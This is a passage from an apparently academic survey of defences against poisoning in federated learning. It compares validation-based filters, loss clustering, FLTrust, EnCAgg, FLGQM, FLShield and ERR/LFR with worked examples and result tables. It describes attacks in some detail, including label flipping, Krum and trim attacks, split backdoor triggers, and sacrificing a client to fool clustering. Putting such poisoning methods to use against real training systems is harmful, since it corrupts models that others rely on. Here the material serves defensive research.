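Zeno tests each update separately, but the server averages several updates, and their combined effect can be very different. In the quadratic example, suppose the model is again at x = 0.1 and y = 1, and two honest clients with different data send (−0.25, 0) and (0.05, −0.4). The first update alone raises the loss from 1 to 1.63, and the second alone raises it to 1.31. A filter that tests them separately would reject both, even though their average, (−0.1, −0.2), lowers the loss to 0.32.

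The server can instead compute the aggregate with and without each update and compare the two validation losses. In this example, removing either update makes the result worse, so the server keeps both. For a plain average, the first-order approximation shows how this test differs from Zeno's. Removing an update appears to help whenever its predicted fall in loss is smaller than the round's average. The test therefore judges each update relative to the others, even though it uses validation data. If all the updates are harmful, the least harmful ones still appear useful.

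Testing the aggregate also takes more computation, because with n clients the server has to aggregate n + 1 times, which is slow for rules like Krum that compare every pair of updates. Removing one update from an average of 20 changes the model only slightly, so the error rate on a small validation set may not change at all. If the server uses a robust rule such as the median, several colluders can also hide one another's effect, because removing only one of them may barely change the result.

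### The objection to Zeno's proof

Xie and colleagues give a proof that Zeno converges as fast as ordinary training does without faults, at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise in the validation loss. They conclude that one validation example per round is enough in theory. Molodtsov and colleagues identify an error in the proof.

The proof starts with a bound on the change in validation loss, L(w′) − L(w), where w is the old model and w′ is the new one. It then takes the expectation over the validation sample and replaces L with F, the true loss. This step is valid for w, because the server had w before it drew the sample, so the expectation of L(w) is F(w). It is not valid for w′, because the server used the sample to decide which updates to include. Since w′ depends on the sample, the expectation of L(w′) generally differs from F(w′).

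For example, suppose two updates would each give a true loss of 1.0, but on a small sample the measured loss of each is either 0.9 or 1.1, independently and with equal probability. The server picks the update with the lower measured loss, which is 0.9 three times out of four. The expected measured loss of its choice is therefore 0.95, although the true loss is still 1.0. The gap grows with more candidates or a noisier sample. Even if the server draws the sample after the updates arrive, so that each update is independent of it, the selection still depends on the sample.

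A correct bound must include a term for the gap between the validation loss and the true loss at the models the server might choose. Molodtsov and colleagues include such a term in the analysis of BANT, their own method, which uses trust weights. Their bound on the average squared gradient has the form

(terms from ordinary training) + 3δ + 4ζ(N).

The term ζ(N) measures the error from using N validation examples instead of the full distribution they come from. It shrinks roughly as 1/N. The term δ measures how much the clients' data differ, and more validation data from the same source does not reduce it. Neither term shrinks with more training rounds.

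The bound for Zeno++ contains a term for the mismatch between the validation gradient and the true gradient. Xie and colleagues make this term vanish by making the step size smaller and smaller while keeping the penalty comparatively large. But Zeno++ would then reject every update, including one identical to the server's own step, because the penalty would exceed the predicted fall in loss by more than the threshold allows. With settings that allow Zeno++ to accept any updates, part of the mismatch term remains.

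### How often 100 examples give the wrong order

Suppose update A would give a model with 70 per cent accuracy and update B one with 68 per cent. Suppose also that A's model alone is right on 11 per cent of examples and B's alone on 9 per cent, while on the remaining 80 per cent both are right or both are wrong. On 100 validation examples, A's expected lead is two correct answers. The standard deviation of this lead is

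√(100 × (0.20 − 0.02²)) ≈ 4.5,

which is more than twice the lead itself. Using the normal approximation, B comes out ahead about 29 per cent of the time, and the two tie in another 8 per cent of cases. With 1,000 examples, B comes out ahead about 7 per cent of the time. Getting this below 5 per cent takes roughly 1,300 examples.

Much larger differences in accuracy are easy to detect. If B's model had only 50 per cent accuracy and the two models differed in correctness on 30 per cent of examples, B would score higher on 100 validation examples less than once in 10,000 trials. So a small validation set can catch crude attacks, but it cannot reliably rank honest updates or detect an attack that lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points per round.

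This may be why Xie and colleagues found that Zeno still worked with a single validation example per round when eight of 20 clients flipped their labels. Zeno also draws a new sample each round, so a client that gets an unlucky score in one round may score better in the next. With a fixed validation set, the same scoring error can recur throughout training.

Molodtsov and colleagues used a fixed validation set and varied its size between 100 and 1,000 examples on CIFAR-10. Two of their methods trained stably even with 100 examples. The third, which searches for the combination of client weights with the lowest validation loss, failed with 100 and was unstable with up to 200. The more freely a server can optimise against a small sample, the more it fits that sample's noise. The same selection effect invalidates Zeno's proof.

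### Validation data that differ from the clients' data

A larger sample helps only if it comes from the right distribution. Zeno's analysis assumes that the validation loss equals the true loss on average, so when clients have different data, the server needs examples representative of all of them. Molodtsov and colleagues consider this unrealistic because collecting such data undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

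Missing classes cause the most obvious problem. Suppose the validation set has no images of frogs and an honest client has mostly frogs. The client's update makes the model more likely to predict "frog" for any image, so the loss rises on the other nine classes, and the server cannot measure the improvement on frogs. The filter is likely to reject the only client whose data can teach the model this class. The server would also miss an attack that only affects frogs, just as it would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from its data.

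Mai and colleagues deliberately used imperfect server data. For CIFAR-10, they took 900 images from STL-10, another photograph collection, with 100 images for each class except frogs, which had none. For EMNIST, they generated 900 characters in a cursive font at different sizes and angles. Many EMNIST classes contain both upper-case and lower-case letters, but the synthetic set had only one case for each. Models trained only on the server data reached about 22 per cent accuracy on both datasets.

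They then used these data to discard the lower-scoring half of the updates before computing the geometric median, without extra training on the server. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No filter, b = 0 | Loss filter, b = 0 | No filter, b = 0.3 | Loss filter, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 61.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.3 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 66.1 | 56.6 |
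| EMNIST, α = 0.1 | 85.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 67.1 |
| EMNIST, α = 0.3 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 71.4 |

The filter lowered accuracy in every case. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest updates, which the geometric median would have used well, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Discarding half of the updates lowered accuracy by at most 4 points when every client was honest, but by 9 to 14 points at b = 0.3. The larger loss suggests that attackers also made up a greater share of the updates after filtering than before. The experiment does not show how much of this comes from the unusual server data and how much from the uneven client data. Adding server learning changes the result considerably, as a later section explains.

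Validation data from an outside source can also work well. In their heart-recording experiment, Molodtsov and colleagues used 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection, instead of data from the five hospitals. Their own methods still detected atrial fibrillation reliably under most attacks. The task has only two classes, so 100 recordings can cover both, although rare forms of either may be missing.

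### Who holds the data and what the test costs

The server may have had trusted data before training began. It can also get data from a trusted third party or, as Xie and colleagues suggest, from trusted clients that add noise to their examples before uploading them. Mai and colleagues mention test clients and beta users as sources. These users may be more technically skilled than the general population or own newer devices, so their data may be trustworthy but unrepresentative.

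If no server has data of its own, an honest client can take over the server's role. In a network without a server, each node can test its neighbours' updates on its own training data. Nodes don't have to share data, but each one judges updates by how well they suit its own data. A model that has already fitted those examples may also have little room to improve on them, so useful updates can look harmful. Xie and colleagues require the validation data to be separate from the training data. A node can meet this requirement by setting some examples aside, which leaves fewer for training.

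These tests also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A server that uses secure aggregation therefore needs an additional cryptographic protocol to run any of the tests.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of validation examples. With 20 clients and four examples, Zeno evaluates the current model and 20 candidates on each example, for a total of 84 evaluations. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 190 pairwise distances that Krum calculates. They assume that an evaluation takes about as long as a distance calculation, but it takes longer for convolutional networks, which use each parameter many times per image. With 100 examples, the number of evaluations rises to 2,100.

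Zeno++ needs much less computation. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the server computed a validation gradient from 128 examples once every ten updates, an average of 12.8 example gradients per update. An older gradient is less accurate, and the error bound for Zeno++ grows with the square of the maximum delay.

Molodtsov and colleagues measured an average of 38 seconds per round for Zeno on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 seconds without a defence. These times include training all the clients on one machine. In a real deployment, clients train in parallel on their own devices, so the server's share of the total time could be quite different.

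### Clustering clients by their loss

A server can avoid choosing either a threshold or a fixed share by looking for a gap between good and bad losses. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, propose the following procedure for each round:

1. The server computes the validation loss of every client's model.
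2. It divides these losses into two groups with 2-means clustering, which assigns each loss to the nearer of two centres and then moves each centre to the mean of its group. The centres start at the lowest and highest loss.
3. It averages the models in the low-loss group and discards the others.

The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. Kritharakis and colleagues tested the method with ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Training lasted 50 rounds, and five clients began attacking in round 15. The table shows the mean percentage accuracy after the attacks began, averaged over three runs. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing.

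| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, label flipping | CIFAR-10, sign flipping | CIFAR-10, noise | Fashion-MNIST, label flipping | MNIST, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 88.7 | 98.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 43.1 | 49.8 |
| Krum | 60.3 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 43.2 | 48.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.4 | 33.2 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 35.8 | 41.3 |
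| Plain average | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 38.2 | 36.7 |

Loss-based clustering has its clearest advantage against label flipping on the two simpler datasets. The attackers all change their labels in the same way, so their updates can resemble one another more closely than honest updates do. This causes Krum and Multi-Krum to select malicious updates, but updates trained on the wrong labels still produce a high loss on trusted data. On CIFAR-10, however, Multi-Krum matched or slightly outperformed loss-based clustering under all three attacks. Kritharakis and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as consistently more accurate than these baselines.

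The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. Half of the clients were malicious, more than the guarantees for Krum and the median allow. The server also scored clients on far more examples than in the experiments described above. It used part of the standard test set to measure accuracy and the rest to score clients. The reported split leaves about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for scoring, as many as each client had for training.

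All the experiments used IID data, and Kritharakis and colleagues leave uneven data to future work. This matters because 2-means produces two groups whenever the losses differ, even if every client is honest. Discarding the high-loss group does little harm when the data is IID, since the remaining clients have similar data, but with uneven data it would tend to remove the clients with unusual examples.

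The paper omits the full convergence proofs and sketches an argument for a simpler rule that keeps only the model with the lowest loss. The argument assumes that the validation loss is within δ of the true loss for every possible model, which avoids the error in Zeno's proof. The paper suggests δ shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N validation examples. This looks optimistic, because the sampling error of an average normally shrinks only as 1/√N, even for a single fixed model.

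An attacker could also exploit the clustering step by sacrificing one client. Suppose five honest models have a validation loss of 1, four malicious models have a loss of 3 and a fifth malicious model has a loss of 100. The centres start at 1 and 100, so the models with a loss of 3 join the honest group. Its centre moves to about 1.9, the clustering stops, and the server averages the four malicious models with the five honest ones. Clustering the logarithms of the losses would not help here, because the starting centres would be 0 and 4.6 and the four malicious models, at 1.1, would still be closer to the honest group.

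## Ways to combine the two tests

A limit on update length would probably have removed the sacrificed model in the last example, because a loss of 100 usually takes a very large change in the parameters. The harmful models with a loss of 3 would then have stood out. A server can combine a geometric test with a validation test in four main ways:

1. Reject an update if it fails either test, so that only updates that pass both enter the aggregate.
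2. Reject an update only if it fails both tests.
3. Merge the two signals into one score, and use it as a threshold or as a trust weight.
4. Form groups of updates with one test and apply the other test to each group.

The two-stage defences in the next section, such as UBAR and RoFSL, mostly follow the first design.

### An example with 100 clients

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are compromised. The geometric test catches 80 per cent of bad updates and falsely rejects 10 per cent of honest ones. The validation test catches 70 per cent and falsely rejects 15 per cent.

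If the two tests make their errors independently, a bad update passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the first design leaves 1.8 bad updates on average. An honest update passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.85, which leaves about 53.6. The last column of the table shows the case without independence for bad updates, where every bad update that passes the geometric test also passes validation.

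| Rule | Bad updates left | Honest updates left | Bad share, independent errors | Bad share, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30% |
| Geometry alone | 6 | 63 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Validation alone | 9 | 59.5 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Reject if either test fails | 1.8 | 53.6 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| Reject only if both fail | 13.2 | 69.0 | 16.1% | 11.5% |

The first design is clearly the best of these at removing bad updates when the two tests make independent errors. If the tests share a blind spot, it is worse than geometry alone, because validation removes none of the six bad updates that geometry missed but still removes 15 per cent of the honest ones.

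A second test lowers the share of bad updates only if it removes a larger fraction of the bad survivors than of the honest ones. Here it must catch more than 15 per cent of the six bad survivors, or 0.9 of an update on average. Its catch rate across all bad updates matters much less. A validation test that caught only 40 per cent of all bad updates, but half of those the geometric test missed, would lower the bad share to 5.3 per cent.

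It is optimistic to assume that the two tests miss attacks independently, because a small update usually passes a geometric filter and also changes the validation loss very little. An attacker can therefore pass both tests by keeping each update small. A later section covers such updates.

The second design does badly in this example because the geometric test rejects 24 bad updates and only 7 honest ones, and validation then readmits about 7 of the bad ones and 6 of the honest ones. The design makes more sense when attackers are rare and false rejections are the main concern. If all 100 clients are honest, rejecting updates that fail either test removes 23.5 updates on average, compared with 1.5 when only updates that fail both tests are rejected.

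The two tests can also wrongly reject the same honest clients, which weakens this advantage. A client with rare data may send an unusual update that also raises the loss on a validation set that lacks the client's classes. If every honest update that fails the geometric test also fails validation, the second design rejects 10 of the 100 honest clients, as many as the geometric test alone. These are also likely to be the same clients in every round, so the model may never learn their classes.

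### Merging the signals into one score

The server can merge the two scores instead of making two separate yes-or-no decisions, but it must then decide how far a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on the other. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. An update with 0.9 for geometry and 0.1 for validation has the same average as one with 0.5 for each. If the server multiplies the scores instead, the first update gets 0.09 and the second 0.25. Averaging therefore lets an attacker compensate for harmful behaviour by imitating the shape of honest updates, which is much harder when the server multiplies the scores.

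Using the score as a trust weight reduces a suspicious update's influence without removing it. If the 30 bad updates have an average weight of 0.2 and the 70 honest ones 0.8, the bad ones hold 9.7 per cent of the total weight. A low total weight limits their effect only if the server also limits the length of each update. The attacker's update from the earlier six-client example, (−54, −8), would move the aggregate by more than 0.5 even with 1 per cent of the weight.

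A server can also reject some clients and then weight the rest. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) weights the clients that pass a similarity filter by their similarity scores, so that a bad update that passes the filter has less influence.

Loven (2025) combines a distance-based outlier test with a reputation that each client builds up over many rounds, instead of with a validation test. This history can expose a client that is slightly suspicious in every round, but a new client has no history, and an attacker can build a good reputation before attacking.

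### When the order matters

If each test compares one update at a time with a fixed threshold, the order of the tests does not affect which updates are kept, because an update has to pass both. The order matters when a test's result for one update depends on which other updates are present.

When each test ranks the updates it receives and discards the worst, the order of the tests can change which updates survive. Suppose there are four updates, P, Q, R and S, and both tests rank S worst. The geometric test ranks R second worst, and the validation test ranks P second worst. Whichever test runs first removes S. The second test then removes P if it is the validation test, or R if it is the geometric test.

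Nearest-neighbour scores have the same property. In the ten-client example from Bareilles and colleagues, Multi-Krum kept three Byzantine clients at 0.99 and rejected three honest clients at −1. A later validation test could remove the Byzantine updates but not restore the honest ones, so the aggregate would be 0. If validation removed the Byzantine updates first and the server lowered f from 3 to 0, Multi-Krum could keep all seven honest updates and return their average, −0.43. The server must lower f because seven updates with f = 3 violate Krum's condition n > 2f + 2.

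The results of leave-one-out tests, which compare the aggregate with and without each update, also depend on whether the tests run before or after the geometric filter. In the earlier quadratic example, two honest updates each raised the loss on their own, but their average lowered it from 1 to 0.32. Suppose the leave-one-out test runs first and keeps both, and a geometric filter then removes (−0.25, 0). The server applies the remaining update alone, and the loss rises to 1.31. If the leave-one-out test ran last, it would detect that the remaining update raises the loss, and the server would reject it.

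The order of the tests always affects the total computation, since the second test only examines the updates that pass the first. In the example with 100 clients, each test rejects about 31 updates, so the test that needs less computation should go first. This is usually the geometric test, and running it first saves the server nearly a third of the model evaluations. Running validation first helps more when the geometric test compares every pair of updates. Krum needs 4,950 distances for 100 updates but only about 2,300 for the 68 or 69 that pass validation.

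### FLTrust and the trusted reference direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, take a shortcut that uses trusted data without testing any client's model on it. The server holds a small clean dataset, called the root dataset, typically with 100 examples. In each round, it does the following:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update, g₀.
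2. It computes the cosine similarity c_i between g₀ and each client's update g_i, and sets the trust score to TS_i = max(0, c_i).
3. It rescales each client's update to the length of its own, ḡ_i = g_i · ‖g₀‖/‖g_i‖.
4. It adds a multiple of the weighted average, Σ TS_i ḡ_i / Σ TS_i, to the model.

Like Zeno++, FLTrust is a geometric filter that relies on trusted data. If the server takes a single gradient step on the root dataset, g₀ points in the direction that lowers the root loss fastest. FLTrust rescales all updates to the same length, so ranking clients by cosine similarity is equivalent, to first order, to ranking them by how much they should reduce that loss. This is why FLTrust, unlike Krum, doesn't need an honest majority to define what is normal. However, weaknesses in the root dataset also become weaknesses in the filter. For example, FLTrust can give zero weight to a client whose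 classes are missing from that dataset. If the server added a loss test on the same 100 examples, the two tests would share many of their errors, as in the last column of the table above.

The six updates from the geometry section show how the weights work. Suppose the server's update is (0.5, 2.0). The four similar honest updates get trust scores between 0.94 and 0.99, the unusual honest update E = (−2.0, 1.0) gets 0.22, and the attacker gets 0. The aggregate is (0.77, 1.79), which is 0.37 from the honest average, closer than the results of most rules in the earlier comparison. If the server's update were (1.0, 2.0) instead, E would be perpendicular to it and get no weight, and the aggregate would be 0.63 from the honest average.

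Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with 20 per cent of clients compromised by default. The table shows the test error in per cent on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients whose data are moderately uneven. The Krum attack optimises malicious updates against Krum, and the trim attack optimises them against the trimmed mean and median. The adaptive attack optimises them against FLTrust by searching for directions that push the aggregate as far as possible the wrong way. It assumes the attacker knows everything, including g₀.

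| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Label flipping | 21 | 56 | 27 | 45 | 18 |
| Krum attack | 24 | 90 | 52 | 64 | 18 |
| Trim attack | 81 | 51 | 72 | 75 | 20 |
| Adaptive attack on FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent. Without an attack, FLTrust stays within four percentage points of the plain average. When compromised clients multiplied their updates by a large factor to plant a backdoor, the backdoor's success rate was 2 per cent under FLTrust, compared with 96 per cent under the trimmed mean and the median. FLTrust's rescaling step cancels that factor.

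Further tests on unevenly distributed MNIST digits show what each step contributes. Without rescaling, the error under the scaled backdoor attack was 94 per cent. Without clipping negative scores to zero, the error was 28 per cent with no attack and at least 90 per cent under every attack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to harm from updates that point against g₀. But multiplying such an update by its negative score reverses its direction, so the more likely cause is the denominator, Σ c_i, which can come close to zero or turn negative. Training on the server's data alone gave an error of 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust.

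The composition of the root dataset mattered more than its size. Cao and colleagues found 100 examples sufficient on MNIST. They also varied the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. On CIFAR-10, where an even root dataset has 10 per cent from each class, raising one class's share to 40 per cent increased the error under the adaptive attack from 20 to 27 per cent. With 60 per cent from one class, the error was 68 per cent, and with 80 per cent the model failed even without an attack.

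Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust's error stayed close to that of averaging without an attack, with up to 60 per cent of clients compromised on CIFAR-10 and up to 40 per cent on a set of smartphone motion recordings. Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model lies within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that all clients' data come from the same distribution as the root dataset. Even then, the remaining error grows roughly with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples, so the guarantee is weak for 100 examples and thousands of parameters.

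### EnCAgg and trusted clients

A server without clean data may still know a few clients it can trust, such as devices that its own staff operate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, use at least two such clients to anchor a clustering of the updates:

1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It computes the distances between the trusted clients in this plane and picks a fairly small one as the clustering radius, ε. The pair at that distance becomes the reference.
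3. It runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points into a cluster when enough of them lie within ε of one another and marks isolated points as noise.
4. It takes the cluster that contains the reference pair as the honest one, or the nearest cluster if both are noise. It then drops members of this cluster that are too far from every trusted client.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server runs DBSCAN again. These points act as bridges to isolated honest updates, which can now join the cluster.
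6. The server averages the real updates in the final honest cluster.

The trusted clients solve two problems that ordinary clustering has. They identify the honest cluster even if the attackers form a larger one, and they set a radius that shrinks with the updates during training. DBSCAN doesn't need a fixed number of clusters, so the server doesn't have to reject half the clients in a round without an attack. The distance limit in step 4 counters attackers who send a chain of updates, each within ε of the next, that leads away from the honest cluster.

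Like FLTrust, EnCAgg is a geometric test with an outside source of trust. It doesn't check whether an update lowers a loss, and it works in only two dimensions. If two updates are close in those two dimensions, the paper's bound on their squared distance in the full space still contains the term 2(n − 1)(d − 2)λ₂, where n is the number of clients, d is the number of parameters, and λ₂ is the variance along the second direction. With 100 clients and 10,000 parameters, the term is about two million times λ₂. The bound describes an extreme case, but it doesn't rule out harmful changes in the other 9,998 dimensions.

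The method also relies on malicious updates differing more from honest ones than honest updates differ from one another, which is not true of the small coordinated shifts described earlier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, which excludes an attacker who aims to submit updates close to those of the trusted clients.

### FLGQM and the sum of two scores

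*FLGQM* (2023), named for its geometric and qualitative metrics, combines a geometric score with a true validation score. Other clients supply the validation data, so the server needs none of its own.

The server applies the geometric test first. It rejects a client's model if that model has negative cosine similarity with either the client's model from the previous round or the previous global model. It then gives each remaining model a geometric score equal to its similarity to the global model multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the two models grows.

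The server then sends the surviving models to a random set of clients that are not training in this round, and these clients measure each model's accuracy on their own data. The server takes a trimmed mean of each model's reported accuracies, which limits the effect of a few false reports, and uses a logarithm to convert it into a quality score. It adds the quality score to the geometric score and uses the sum as the model's weight in the average.

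The geometric half is weaker than it appears, because FLGQM compares whole models instead of updates. A model changes only slightly in one round, so the old and new parameters point in almost the same direction whichever way the update points. If an update is a tenth as long as the parameter vector, the cosine similarity between the two models is at least √(1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.995. The similarity can be negative only if the update is longer than the parameter vector. A client that reverses the sign of an ordinary update therefore passes both direction checks. The distance factor has an effect, but the distance from the previous global model is just the length of the update. The geometric score therefore mainly favours short updates, and the validators have to detect updates that point in the wrong direction.

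The experiments used 100 clients for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with moderately uneven data and 20 per cent of clients malicious. Under label flipping, small coordinated shifts and two optimised attacks, FLGQM's accuracy stayed within 0.88 percentage points of plain averaging with no attack. When half of the clients were malicious, its largest loss on MNIST was 1.19 points. FLTrust generally did slightly worse in the same tests, and the trimmed mean lost 9.6 points on MNIST under small coordinated shifts.

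When the paper removed the quality score and used geometry alone, accuracy fell to about the level of the coordinate-wise median. This supports the claim that validation improves accuracy. But the paper did not test validation alone, so the results do not show whether the geometric score also helps.

Other details of the experiments also raise doubts. FLGQM draws its validators from clients that are not training, but the paper states that all clients trained in every round, which would leave no validators. None of the four attacks involves false accuracy reports. This omission matters because in the hardest setting half of the validators would be malicious on average, which is more than a trimmed mean can withstand. *FLGQM* leaves attacks designed against its own rule to future work.

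### FLShield and the validation of groups

Sending clients' individual models to validators creates a privacy risk, because a malicious validator may be able to reconstruct training images from them. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by sending validators representative models, each a mixture of several similar updates. In the paper's tests, a known reconstruction attack produced only unrecognisable images from these mixtures.

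FLShield has two ways to build them. The first uses K-means clustering and averages the updates in each cluster. The second builds one representative model for each client i,

E_i = w + (1 − τ)u_i + τ · Σ a_ij u_j / Σ a_ij,

where w is the current model, u_i the client's update, and both sums run over the other clients j. The weight a_ij is max(0, cos(u_i, u_j))/‖u_j‖, so updates in similar directions count for more and very long ones for less. Kabir and colleagues set τ to 0.75, which means that a client's own update makes up only a quarter of its representative model.

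FLShield uses geometry to group updates and validation to judge them. Colluders who send similar updates can get past Krum by forming the tightest group, but in FLShield their updates are mostly combined with one another, which makes their representative models worse and easier to detect. Validation depends on this grouping because, with 30 bad updates among 100, a random group of ten would contain no bad update only about 2 per cent of the time, and nearly every group would mix good and bad updates.

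Randomly chosen clients then validate the representative models. For each class, a validator reports how much the average loss on its own examples falls when a representative model replaces the current one. The server removes outlying reports, averages the rest and scores each representative model by its worst class. It keeps the highest-scoring half, traces those models back to individual updates, clips the length of each update and averages the clipped updates.

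Honest validators agree more when they report each class separately, even if one has mostly coats and another mostly shirts. Scoring a model by its worst class also exposes targeted attacks. Suppose a poisoned model lowers the loss by 0.05 on nine classes and raises it by 0.3 on the tenth, while an honest one lowers it by 0.01 on all ten. The poisoned model has the higher average score, 0.015 to 0.01, but its worst class scores −0.3. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, using the average instead of the worst class reduced accuracy on the attacked class from 83.6 to 73.0 per cent.

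In the main experiments, 40 per cent of clients were compromised. In the label-flipping attack, these clients labelled the cars in their data as trucks. In the backdoor attack, they divided a trigger pattern into four parts, and each client trained on one part. The table gives percentages. FLAME clusters updates and clips their lengths. The last row shows the results of removing every malicious update, given perfect knowledge of which updates are malicious.

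| Defence | Cars recognised, CIFAR-10 | Cars classified as trucks, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.7 | 42.1 | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| Geometric median | 52.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 91.4 |
| FLAME | 48.9 | 45.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| FLTrust | 57.2 | 35.3 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
| FLShield, clusters | 81.1 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| FLShield, one model per client | 83.6 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
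| Perfect removal | 83.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

FLShield comes close to perfect removal in every column, and no other defence does so consistently. FLTrust does much worse here than in its own paper, probably because a higher fraction of clients is compromised and because these attacks don't depend on very long updates, so rescaling doesn't stop them. The geometric median, FLTrust and both versions of FLShield all reached 80 to 81 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a crude attack that sends the reversed average of the honest updates. Combining the tests therefore gave an advantage only against targeted attacks.

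FLShield is also one of the few combined defences with evidence that both signals matter. When Kabir and colleagues set τ to 0, so that validators tested each client's update without mixing in similar ones, the defence failed. They attribute this to mixtures generalising better across classes. Validating single updates may still work with other scoring rules, because scoring by the worst class is especially harsh on a client that has seen only a few classes.

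Another result shows that a small share of malicious updates is not necessarily safe, which matters when interpreting the percentages in the 100-client example. When the server averaged the accepted representative models instead of the individual updates behind them, malicious updates contributed only 8.6 per cent of the mixture, but the backdoor still succeeded 51 per cent of the time. When the server averaged the individual updates, the backdoor succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time.

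Kabir and colleagues also tested malicious validators who knew the defence and optimised their false reports to look normal while promoting poisoned models. The server still caught every malicious update, except under the backdoor attack in the clustered version, when it caught 90 per cent. Without the outlier check on reports, it caught only 10 per cent of malicious updates in a label-flipping test. An attacker can also poison less data to get a better validation score, but with four poisoned images per batch of 64, the backdoor succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time, even with plain averaging.

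The method depends on an honest majority among both the updates and the validators. It also keeps half of the representative models regardless of how many clients are malicious. With one model per client and b = 0.4, it would discard a sixth of the honest updates even if it ranked the models perfectly, and without an attack it would discard half. Using one model per client also requires more communication. With 100 clients and ten validators for each model, the server sends 1,000 models per round, compared with 50 if it forms five clusters. Kabir and colleagues recommend clustering for large systems and one model per client for small ones, where a cluster is more likely to mix honest and malicious updates.

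## Three two-stage defences and their experiments

ERR/LFR, UBAR and RoFSL each run a validation test and a geometric rule in sequence. They differ in the order of the steps and in who holds the trusted data.

| Defence | First step | Second step | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERR and LFR (2019) | Leave-one-out validation test | Krum, trimmed mean or coordinate-wise median | 100 examples at the server |
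| UBAR (2020) | Distance from the node's own model | Loss no higher than that of the node's own model | Each node's training data |
| RoFSL (2026) | Angle or loss filter | Geometric median and norm clipping, then server learning | 900 examples at the server |

### ERR, LFR and their union

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks on robust aggregation rules and then adapted two older defences against data poisoning to stop them. Both adapted defences work as follows:

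1. The server runs the leave-one-out test described earlier on every update. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) measures the update's effect on the error rate, and loss-function-based rejection (LFR) measures its effect on the loss.
2. It removes the c updates that raise the error or loss the most, where c is the number of compromised clients.
3. It applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median to the remaining updates.

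The union of ERR and LFR removes every update that either would remove, so it discards between c and 2c updates. Fang and colleagues assume the server knows c.

The experiments on these defences used MNIST and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Of the 100 clients, 20 were compromised. The data were moderately uneven, with about half of each digit's images going to one group of ten clients. The server had 100 validation examples drawn at random from the test set, so they came from the same distribution as the test data.

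Cao and colleagues later used the same attacks against FLTrust. The Krum attack starts from the current global model and moves every parameter by the same amount, opposite to the direction in which it was about to change. One compromised client sends the resulting model, with the largest shift that the attacker expects Krum to accept. The other 19 send models within a distance of 0.01 of it, so it has 19 very close neighbours. In the trim attack, the compromised clients set each parameter separately, sending values three to four standard deviations below the mean if the parameter was about to rise and equally far above if it was about to fall.

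In these tests, the attacker saw only the compromised clients' data and had to estimate the means and directions from that data. The table shows the test error in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| Krum with ERR | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| Krum with LFR | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| Krum with the union | 14 | 48 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 15 | 23 |
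| Trimmed mean with ERR | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean with LFR | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean with the union | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| Median with ERR | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Median with LFR | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Median with the union | 13 | 19 | 14 |

LFR fully offsets the effect of the trim attack on the trimmed mean and the median. It helps Krum much less against the Krum attack, where even the union leaves an error of 48 per cent. In several other cases, adding a filter increases the error.

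### Why LFR stops the trim attack

The trimmed mean discards the 20 largest and 20 smallest values of each parameter. Under the trim attack, all the malicious values lie at one end, so the rule removes all of them, but it also removes 20 honest values from the other end. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 60 honest values lies about 0.42 standard deviations from the honest mean.

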